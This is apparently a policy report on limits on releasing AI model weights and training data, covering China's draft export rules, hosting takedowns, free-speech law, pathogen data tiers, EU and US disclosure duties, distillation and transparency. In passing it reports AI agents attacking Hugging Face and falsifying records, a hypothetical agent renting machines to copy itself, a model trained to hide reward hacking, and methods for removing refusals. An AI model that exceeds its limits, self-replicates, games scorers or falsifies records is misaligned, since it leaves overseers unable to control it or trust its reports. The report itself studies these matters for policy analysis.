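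The draft is weak evidence that a government has found a way to prevent loss of control by limiting release. Its toughest provisions deal with misuse and state security, and its provision on model weights lets a company publish them after filing a form.

### From registration to a final rule

One part of the announcement took effect at once, and since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting any technology on the list, even if the export was already under way. They must judge for themselves whether they are covered. Registration applies to selling technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad and putting its owner under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk found no such system in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks Beijing is collecting data to decide what to license. The registration form has a space for exports made without a contract,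 which may be meant for open release.

DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement, according to a social media account run by China's state broadcaster (etnet, *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用*, 2026). The account had an obvious interest in showing that the system works smoothly, but its report is a sign that registration was not being used to hold back weights in October.

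Companies influenced the text. Officials began work on it in the first half of 2026, and two lawyers quoted by etnet say the published version reflects several of the companies' concerns. In July, Reuters had reported meetings between the ministry and firms including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limits on the most advanced models, open and closed. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, a Transpacifica newsletter by Graham Webster of Stanford, advised readers at the time to watch for laboratories that stopped publishing their best models.

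Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights that autumn, but it is unclear whether the draft was the reason. Webster notes that Alibaba had already kept a leading model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons, while DeepSeek and others continued to publish theirs. Ding and Anderson describe reductions in the hacking ability of Tencent's and Moonshot's models, which are easier to connect with the draft because they match its entries on malicious code. Both companies acted before any final rule existed, which suggests that a Chinese ministry can change what developers publish without refusing a licence.

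The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, defended the draft as routine and repeated the promise of quick approval for open-source AI. On 3 December, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal. If the final catalogue keeps the automatic licence, Beijing will know about each large open release in advance, but it will not have committed itself to judging whether the release is safe. The filing would also give officials a chance to pressure the company. No one can tell from the draft whether officials would still grant the licence automatically if a model alarmed them.

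### After publication, the hosts and the clouds

Governments have weaker tools once a model's weights have been released. Webster expects that a company ordered to withdraw published weights might formally comply by taking them off its main page, with no practical effect. A download site such as Hugging Face can remove every copy it recognises, and it can find exact copies automatically by comparing the files' digital fingerprints. But changing a single number in a file changes its fingerprint, and someone can always put the original on a server abroad.

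Removal is still worth something, because it makes the model harder to find, and careless operators are the people most likely to give up.

How much a law limits open release depends more on the publisher's nationality than on the quality of the law. Webster wrote in July that Chinese laboratories supplied practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models. If so, a strict Chinese rule would hold back most of the strong open models, far more than a strict American rule would. American authorities would have to act once the models arrived, through the companies that host them. This could have some effect, since Z.AI already sells its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's, and an order to those services would reach many customers in a day.

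Cloud companies also rent out the chips on which people run their own copies. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to keep the ability to shut down the machines those customers were using. A similar duty covering customers who run models would help against loss of control no matter who published the weights, because a runaway copy needs hardware, and most owners of enough hardware to run Kimi K3 would not be hard to trace.

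The duty would work less well for small models. A cloud company can see that a customer has rented one chip, but it cannot tell which program is running on it without reading the customer's private data. The duty also would not cover chips in somebody's office.

### Where the users go

Critics argue that limits move AI use to places where it is harder to observe. A customer who loses access to an open model through a reputable host may download it and run it at home, or turn to a host in a country that doesn't cooperate with foreign police. The model then has fewer users, but less is known about them.

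An invented example shows when this makes matters worse. Suppose 1,000 people run agents on an open model, 900 through hosting companies and 100 on their own machines. The government orders the hosts to drop the model, so 700 of their users switch to a closed model and the other 200 set up their own copies. Assume that the closed model's provider catches 99 of every 100 dangerous cases in time and that nobody catches any on private machines. The table expresses the risk as the number of completely unsupervised users who would create the same amount.

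| Situation | Hosts catch 99 in 100 dangerous cases | Hosts catch half |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 109 | 550 |
| After the order | 307 | 307 |
| If nobody had published the weights and all 1,000 used the closed model | 10 | 10 |

The order cuts the number of people using the open model from 1,000 to 300, but it nearly triples the risk if the hosts had been watchful. If they had been careless, it reduces the risk by almost half. The order does more good than harm only if the hosts had been missing more than about 23% of dangerous cases. Before ordering companies to stop hosting an open model, a government should find out how carefully they monitor its use. Requiring them to monitor it better might reduce the risk more.

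The bottom row shows that displacement is a much weaker objection to a limit that applies before publication, because there are no copies for users to take elsewhere. The objection still applies in full when users can switch to a foreign substitute, as they could in late 2026. It also applies to misuse, perhaps more strongly, because criminals have a reason to look for an unobserved host, while careless operators merely end up with one.

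### Are weights speech?

Courts could also strike down an American limit under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Judges are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before anyone may publish, and a licence for publishing weights looks like such a rule.

Supporters of this argument rely on disputes over encryption in the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to post the source code of an encryption program he had written, and a federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999. It reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion with too little review by judges. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. In 2000,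 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, in *Junger v. Daley*.

The argument is that if source code is speech, model weights are too. Researchers publish weights to show what they have made, and other researchers study and alter them and publish the results. On this view, forbidding a laboratory to post its weights would be like making it leave the main finding out of a paper.

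The reply is that people write and read source code, whereas model weights are billions of numbers produced by a training run, and no one can read them. They are useful almost entirely for what a computer does with them. Even the panel that sided with Bernstein said that not all software is expressive. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs (*Universal City Studios v. Corley*). The court accepted that the program was speech but still allowed the government to regulate what the program did. A rule aimed at what a program does is lawful if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not burden much more speech than it needs to.

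The reply seems to me the stronger position for very large models, but it would not let a government impose any limit it chose. Under the *Corley* standard, a court would want evidence that publication adds to a real danger and that the limit would reduce it. If an equally capable Chinese model were already available for download, the government would struggle to show that its limit would reduce the danger. A rule would be easier to defend if it depended on measured danger, covered few models and gave the developer a quick appeal to a judge. The Senate draft apparently would provide such an appeal.

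The question of free speech matters less for rules on cloud companies, because renting out chips or leaving an agent running unattended is more conduct than speech. It matters more for rules on training data, much of which is text that people wrote for others to read.

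## Limits on publishing and using training data

A rule on training data can stop a developer from publishing a dataset or stop anyone from training on it. China's draft catalogue would instead restrict a finished model because of the "important data" used to train it.

Published training data lets others build new models of any size or design, which they can't do with weights alone, and it stays useful after the original model is out of date. It also lets outsiders check what the original model learned. If a model does well on an exam, researchers can search the training data for the exam questions. With only the weights, they have to guess from the model's answers. Other teams can also repeat the training to check whether a published result holds.

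Nobody can run an agent from a dataset without first paying to train a model on it. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, at six operations per active parameter per token. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour (both round assumptions), the training costs about $8 million. Careless operators will not pay that, so a limit on publishing general datasets would restrain laboratories and well-funded groups, and would affect careless operators only through the models those groups later release.

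### Which data matters for networked AI

| Kind of data | Examples | How others could replace it | Bearing on networked AI | Evidence that a limit would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | Web pages, books, program code | Scrape and clean the same sources | Indirect, since every capable agent needs it | None |
| Specialised dangerous data | Laboratory measurements of viruses | Repeat the laboratory work | Slight; the concern is misuse | Early experiments with biology models |
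| Records of agents at work | Logs of commands, results and reasoning | Run an agent on new tasks | The most direct | Indirect and weak |

Models learn from general text how to program and how networks work, and an escaping agent would use those skills. The same text contributes to nearly all of a model's other skills, and most of it remains on the web whether or not a developer publishes a cleaned copy.

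Agent records are more directly relevant. Each one contains the task, the agent's reasoning, the commands it gave, the computer's output and whether the agent succeeded. Training on successful records can teach a model to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes. It may also teach the model to keep going when it should stop, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. This is a reason to worry about how developers train agents, but it does not show that publishing the records adds to the risk. To test that directly, researchers could train two copies of one model, only one of them on a published set of agent records, and compare how often each exceeds its limits. None of the experiments discussed so far did this.

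A limit on agent records would also be easy to get around. Anyone with a capable open-weight agent can set it tasks and keep the successful runs as training data.

### Tiers for pathogen data

The most developed proposals for restricting datasets concern biology and aim to prevent misuse, above all the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that more than 100 researchers endorsed such controls at a conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on the risks of genetic engineering.

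Their evidence comes from models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text. When the developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, the model did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The model then did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors later fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human viruses. It got better at predicting sequences it had not seen and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

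The fine-tuning result shows that leaving data out of a model achieves little if others can download the data and fine-tune the model on it. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control the data itself, through five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs).

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | Open |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
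| BDL-2 | Data on host range, survival in the environment and evasion of diagnostic tests, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | Data on transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approved uses, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains, for families with pandemic potential | Users screened in advance, in a secure environment with more monitoring |

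Suppose a university plans to measure how thousands of mutations help a coronavirus escape antibodies. Before collecting any data, the lead scientist would classify it using rules from a new, independent Pathogen Data Board. A committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientist could appeal. The data would go into a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where approved outsiders run code on the data and receive only checked results. A vaccine team could train a model there without holding the data itself. England's OpenSAFELY handles health records in a similar way, though nobody has shown that such systems can support large AI training runs.

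Limits on the most hazardous data would also limit the release of model weights, because researchers would not be allowed to take the raw weights of models trained on that data out of the environment. Bloomfield and colleagues also expect the controls to make open release easier for other models. If attackers cannot get the data needed to retrain a model for harm, its developer has less reason to withhold the weights. That benefit would depend on how much dangerous data was already public, since the rules would cover only newly created data.

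This restriction to new data is the scheme's main weakness. Evo 2 improved after training on virus sequences, and scientists have already published many of those. The scheme's upper tiers also assume that a model needs laboratory measurements to learn how dangerous a virus is. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the tiers would need revision if models can generalise widely from such data. BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls* supports the idea but says that nobody is doing the research to confirm that it would gain time.

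How broad the restrictions should be is also unsettled. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes limits on a narrow set of pathogen data and recommends that governments reassess them regularly. Yassif, of the non-profit NTI, leaves open whether controls on human pathogens would be enough or would have to cover more of biology. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, says no expert-backed guidance yet identifies the risky data, so some developers guess.

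A mistake could hinder researchers in an emergency. The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how the levels would have worked early in that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This is sensible, but officials would first have to recognise the outbreak, and open data may help most in the first weeks.

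NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies tiers to the tools instead of the data, also to prevent misuse. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes managed access partly because American biological data is too scattered for researchers to use well. A tiered system might give legitimate users more access to some data than they have now.

None of these schemes is meant to prevent loss of control, and they would be hard to adapt for that purpose. Bloomfield and colleagues favour controls on pathogen data partly because the data takes money and expertise to produce. Agent records are easier to produce, since a person with a rented chip can make more overnight.

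### Duties to describe the data

Other rules push developers to reveal what they trained on. The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the summary's format. Providers of open-source models must also publish this summary, although they are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation requirements.

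The summary is much less detailed than the data itself. A provider reports the amount of text in one of three ranges, the middle one from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. It names large public datasets and lists the web domains that supplied the most content, generally the top 10%, with a shorter list for small companies. For data licensed from rightsholders, it only has to state that licences exist and whether they cover text, images or something else. It can describe other private datasets in general terms unless their use is publicly known, and it never has to reveal the exact mix of data. The European Commission allowed these omissions to protect trade secrets.

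The EU's duty to publish a summary of training content began on 2 August 2025, but its AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries up to 12 January 2026 and found five, none from a major provider (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). Fines can now reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the early record may be a poor guide to compliance since August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

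California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information. Developers must also state whether they bought or licensed the data. The law exempts some systems built only for security, aircraft or national defence.

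These laws mainly help authors, people whose data a developer collected, and researchers. A reader could learn from a summary that a model was trained on program code or another model's outputs, but not whether the training data included records of agents evading their restrictions.

### Duties to share the data

Courts and competition authorities sometimes order a dominant firm to hand over data. In August 2024, US District Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the final judgment of December 2025 requires Google to give qualified competitors its web index and data on what users search for and click. Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case* describes the transfer as a one-time snapshot, which rivals could use to build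 search engines or AI products.

The remedy came into force on 3 February 2026, but Google had shared no data by late May. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) explains that the committee overseeing the remedy had not yet settled licence terms, privacy safeguards or the criteria for qualifying. Google appealed and asked the court to at least exclude generative AI companies such as OpenAI, arguing that they were succeeding without its data. Mehta refused to pause the order but required 45 days' notice before any data was shared, so that Google could ask for a pause again. Google and the Justice Department later asked the appeals court for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

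In the EU, Google's duty to share search data comes from the Digital Markets Act, a law on very large platforms. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted a binding decision on how Google must share it. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) confirms that chatbots with search functions qualify to receive the data, and that sharing must start in January 2027. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google's earlier offer had removed at least 90% of unique queries, and no rival made meaningful use of it.

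The decision requires Google to remove names, addresses and exact times before sharing the data, and to place each user in a group of at least 1,000 with the same location, device type and language. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other data, pass an independent audit before receiving it and at least once a year afterwards, and show it to nobody else. They may use it to improve their search services but not to train general-purpose AI models. The European Commission can also exclude a company on public security grounds.

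Google appealed on 28 September, arguing that the data could still expose people's private searches, according to Mint's *Google challenges EU search-data order* (2026). The rival search engine DuckDuckGo defended the privacy protections. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google has also asked for interim relief, which could delay the duty to share data during the case. Google warned of "irreversible harm", according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Critics of open weights also warn that publishing models could cause irreversible harm. The Commission responded to this risk by choosing and auditing the recipients, which a publisher of weights cannot do.

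### One dataset under two rules

Restricting a dataset seems to contradict a duty to disclose or share it, but in most cases a developer could obey both.

| Dataset | Restriction | Opposing duty | Can a developer obey both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text scraped from the web | The developer may not publish its collection | Name the main domains in an EU summary | Yes, though the list helps others rebuild the collection |
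| Measurements of enhanced viruses | BDL-4, so the data stays in a secure environment | Describe it in an EU summary | Yes, because naming a dataset does not reveal its contents |
| Google's search records | Recipients may not train general-purpose models or pass the data on | Share it with eligible rivals | Yes, if audits catch violations |
| Logs of agents escaping a test | No public release | Show them to independent investigators | Yes, by giving access on the developer's premises |
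| Hazardous data in a model offered as fully open | No public release | Publish all training data | No |

The logs from the attack on Hugging Face are a real example of the fourth case. If they were published as training data, other agents might learn from them how to escape. The access that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues avoided this risk, but OpenAI set the terms. A law could instead require such access.

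Limits on publishing training data conflict with openness rules that require release of the data itself. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) cites a framework from Singapore under which an open-source model should come with all the data needed to retrain it. A developer who trained a model on pathogen measurements could not meet that standard while keeping the measurements in a secure environment. The Open Source Initiative's definition avoids this problem by exempting data that the law forbids a developer to share.

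A strict openness standard can also lead developers to keep their models closed, even when no hazardous data is involved. Qiu and colleagues model a regulator who sets an openness threshold θ between 0 and 1 and charges developers below it an amount p. A developer stays fully closed if p is less than θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁, where δ is its share of the revenue from a closed model, ε is its reputational gain from openness and c is the running cost. The model's performance is α₀ before another firm fine-tunes it and α₁ afterward.

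This example assumes δ = 0.5, ε = 0.15, c = 0.01 and no gain from fine-tuning (α₀ = α₁ = 1). If publishing the weights counts as an openness of 0.5, the penalty must be at least 0.67 to make the developer comply. If the rule also requires the data and raises the threshold to 0.9, the penalty must be at least 1.21. Both minimums are five times as high for a model five times as strong. A regulator who demands the data without raising the penalty may therefore get neither data nor weights from developers of the strongest models. The theoretical model omits safety risks and competition between developers, so it can be used to explain how the incentive works but not to estimate its size.

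### Distillation as a dispute about data

Distillation lets a developer train a model on the answers of someone else's hosted model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, with coding, tool use and agent tasks among the targets. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, the total is about 32 billion tokens. That is about 0.3% of a 10-trillion-token text collection, too little to build a strong model from scratch. But it is roughly a hundred times what O'Brien and colleagues used to retrain their filtered models, so it could be plenty for improving an existing model.

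Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants governments to act against industrial-scale distillation. He argues that China uses it to get around limits on advanced chips and so becomes a "free rider" on American work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Critics reply that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique. Many authors would add that the companies objecting to it trained their own models partly on other people's writing, often without permission.

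A narrow ban would cover fake accounts and large-scale copying in breach of a provider's terms. Contracts and fraud law already forbid much of this, and an American court would struggle to enforce a new ban against a company in China. A broad ban on training with another company's outputs without permission would apply far more widely, including to a university that compares models by training on their answers. It might also apply to a start-up that scraped web pages without knowing that a chatbot had written some of them.

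European rules offer two milder approaches. Under the EU's training summary, a provider must name any model on the market that it used to generate training data, so distillation stays legal but must be disclosed. That section of the summary doesn't cover AI-written text that the provider scraped from the web. The search-data decision lets rivals learn from Google's data but forbids using it to replicate Google's results systematically. The Commission can check this because it knows every recipient and can order an audit. By contrast, the provider of a hosted model may not know who is behind an account.

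A ban on distillation would favour the companies with the strongest hosted models. They could still distil their own large models into cheap small ones, while rivals would need more chips or permission to distil those companies' models. Amodei concedes that a separate ban on American use of Chinese models would protect American companies from competition, but says that this has never been his goal. According to The Decoder, critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of open models to protect its business. The dangers could be real even if Anthropic has a commercial motive to exaggerate them, but such a motive is a reason to seek evidence from other sources.

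Amodei's stated fears are that authoritarian states will gain military or surveillance power and that people will use open models for cyber or biological attacks, neither of which is loss of control. An effective ban on distilling rivals' models without permission could still delay capable open agents, and therefore their use by thousands of unsupervised people. Published estimates of the gap between open and closed models don't show how long that delay would be, because they don't separate out the effect of distillation. The ban would also not affect some of the models that run on the cheapest hardware. DeepSeek, for example, made the small versions of R1 from its own model's outputs, so it needed no rival's permission.

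## What limits on release do to transparency

Critics of release limits argue that keeping weights private hides AI from outside scrutiny. The strength of that objection depends on how much outsiders can learn from published weights and whether they could learn it another way.

### Four kinds of transparency

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) calls a model open if its weights are public, and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. In debates about release, people use "transparency" to mean at least four things.

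| Kind of transparency | A question it would answer | Effect of publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the model | What happens inside the model when it ignores an order to stop? | Large, since anyone with the hardware can examine and alter it |
| Knowing how it was made | Did the developer train it on records of agents evading limits? | Small |
| Reporting its risks | What did the developer's safety tests find? | Small, though outsiders can run their own tests |
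| Seeing who uses it for what | How many people leave it running unattended? | Negative, since nobody can observe private copies |

The faulty agent in the earlier example rents extra machines and starts copies of itself to finish a job. A researcher with the weights can reproduce this fault, examine the network's internal activity when the agent decides to rent a machine, and retrain a copy to see what removes the fault. But the researcher cannot tell from the weights which part of the training caused it, or whether the publisher noticed it and released the agent anyway. Nobody can count the people running the agent at home either, and the authorities would most want to know that number if copies began to spread.

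A company that keeps a model's weights private and hosts the model itself can collect information about its use, such as the number of users, but seldom shares it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that usage was among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

### How open and closed developers score

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compiled by Wan and colleagues, scores developers on 100 indicators covering the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The December 2025 edition rated 13 companies, which averaged 41. The five open-weight developers did better than the eight closed ones in all three areas, according to Stanford CRFM (2025).

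Their overall averages are 50 and about 35. Two unusually forthcoming companies account for the difference, so it isn't good evidence that publishing weights goes with disclosure in general.

| Developers | Flagship model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| IBM and AI21 Labs | Open weights | 81 |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | Open weights | 30 |
| Writer | Closed | Above 70 |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Closed | About 40 |
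| Mistral, Midjourney and xAI | Closed | 15 |

Among the companies whose models matter most for loss of control, the closed developers disclosed more than the open ones. How much a company discloses seems to depend more on what it sells than on whether it publishes weights. IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon, which mainly serve businesses, earned on average around five times as many points as the other companies for disclosing how they built their models. (The figures for Writer and for the four large closed developers are derived from the averages and scores that the index team published.)

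Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, and the company published no technical report for Llama 4. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that Meta released the Llama 4 weights without a public assessment against its own safety framework. IBM, by contrast, lets outside auditors see its training data and was the only company to describe that data well enough for others to reproduce it.

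The index has limits as evidence. Wan and colleagues rated only five open developers, not including Moonshot or Z.AI. Six of the 13 companies submitted no report, so the team collected the information itself. More than half the indicators were new, so the fall in the average from 58 in 2024 partly reflects harder questions. The ratings also predate the EU's power to fine developers for missing documents.

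More recent evidence also suggests that outsiders learn little about how a model was made when a company publishes only its weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders learn more from full publication, as K2-Horizon shows. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that small open developers were also ahead of OpenAI, Google and xAI in publishing the training summaries required by the EU. A limit that stopped a project like K2-Horizon from publishing would deprive the public of far more knowledge than one that stopped a typical open-weight release.

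Much of the secrecy that critics fear already exists without any limits on release. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), citing Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that most of the notable models tracked in 2025 came from industry, that API access was the most common form of release, and that developers rarely shared training code.

### What the EU AI Act requires

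The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended up to July 2026, sets out the main duties of developers of general-purpose models. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not belong in the class.

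| Duty | Who receives the information | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Closed model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | Authorities, on request | Exempt | Required | Required |
| Documentation for companies building on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Those companies | Exempt | Required | Required |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | No set recipient | Required | Required | Required |
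| Summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | The public | Required | Required | Required |
| Safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports and security, Article 55 | Mainly authorities | Not required | Not required | Required |

The training summary is the only document that developers must publish. The exemptions come from Article 53(2), which covers models that are released under a free and open-source licence and whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds the condition that the developer may not charge for the model, and justifies the exemptions on the grounds that open models are transparent by nature. The index scores of Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba give reason to doubt this. An authority that examines the weights does not learn from them how a company tested the model or what data it used.

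Suppose a company trains the model from the earlier cost estimate, which took 10 trillion tokens and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. It does not have to give the authorities technical documentation if it publishes the model under an open-source licence. If a release limit forces it to keep the model closed and it still sells access in Europe, it has to write that documentation. The public then cannot inspect the model, but regulators and business customers get information about how the company made it.

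If the company trains on 20 trillion tokens instead, the total rises to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the company loses the exemption. The same requirements for documentation, testing and incident reporting then apply whether or not it publishes the model. This case is more relevant to loss of control, since the strongest agents are likely to be above the threshold. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control among the risks they should assess. Özcan and colleagues note that the code also accounts for the difficulty of monitoring open-weight models after release, and puts more emphasis on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

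These duties fall mostly on the original developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that threshold is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Retraining it on 300 million tokens, the amount that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models, would take roughly a ten-thousandth of that. So a person could strip the safeguards from a published model and release the altered version without owing a European authority any documentation for it under these rules. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

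### Inspection by the Commission

The EU can also examine closed models under *Article 92*, which lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model either to check compliance when documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse access.

Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the systems that host it, up to everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. This stops the developer from learning which weaknesses the evaluators were looking for and fixing only those.

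Article 5(3) goes further. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can order it to keep a model off the market even before opening formal proceedings. The same law that makes developers disclose information therefore contains a power to delay a release. The Commission could use it against a hosted model at any time, but a developer that announces an open release on the day leaves little time to act. (A developer whose model reaches the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, so officials should have some warning about the largest ones.)

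### State laws in America

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. When they release a new or substantially changed model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law counts a model escaping its developer's control as a possible catastrophic risk. It also requires these large developers to send California summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. This requirement addresses an important gap, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while running inside OpenAI.

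Incident reporting is weaker. Developers generally have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and the agents' falsified records were minor. OpenAI could therefore have argued that it did not have to report the most serious known case of agents exceeding their limits.

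New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 addresses the same subject.

None of the duties described above, in Europe, California or New York, requires a developer to publish weights. Article 53(2) only reduces the paperwork for developers that do. A release limit would therefore not conflict with these rules, but it would reduce transparency because outsiders could no longer carry out some scrutiny in practice.

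### Claiming openness to gain an exemption

A company might try to obtain the Article 53(2) exemption with a release that is open in name only. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) study ways to obey the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. One is "open-washing", where a company advertises a model as open but withholds parts of it, publishes poor documentation, or restricts access through sign-up forms and licence terms. They also imagine subtler versions, such as releasing a model that almost nobody else can afford to run, or releasing one without the safety filters that others would need to use it lawfully.

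The motive is plausible because complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, according to an estimate cited by Yew and colleagues. But most of the behaviour they describe is hypothetical. They acknowledge that there was little documentation of companies exploiting the Act this way, and they wrote before its duties on general-purpose models began to apply.

The Commission has since narrowed the exemption by excluding models that developers charge for. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify because of its licence, however many people download it. Falsely claiming that a model is open also gains a developer nothing if the model has systemic risk, and it never removes the duties on copyright and training summaries. Open-washing is a weakness in European transparency law, but it mostly concerns mid-sized models and has little bearing on loss of control.

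A company that would rather keep its methods secret could cite a limit on release as a reason to withhold test results and training details that the limit doesn't cover. Legislators can prevent this by stating which parts of a release they are restricting.

### What researchers have needed weights for

Some research requires a model's weights and can't be done through a chat window. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found that each model's refusals depended largely on one pattern in its internal activity. When they erased the pattern, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. They needed the weights both to find the pattern and to test it. The finding helps explain why safeguards are so fragile,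 but people also use the method to remove them, including people who want to misuse models.

Another study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), compared levels of access directly. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scorers used in its training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model requests, and failed. This is relevant to loss of control because the attack on Hugging Face was also driven by an attempt to learn how a scorer worked. Four teams are a small sample, and the successful ones had both the weights and the data, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

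Nobody had to publish that model for the experiment to work. The same is true of several other studies already discussed.

| Study | What it investigated | Access it used | Did it depend on public weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | How models refuse requests | Weights | In practice, yes |
| Air and colleagues | Whether agents can copy themselves | Weights on several machines | In practice, yes |
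| FAR.AI | The cost of a jailbreak | Requests to hosted models | No |
| Marks and colleagues | Whether auditors can find a hidden objective | Weights and data for three teams, requests for the fourth | No |
| Wallace and colleagues | How dangerous a retrained gpt-oss could become | Weights, inside OpenAI | No |
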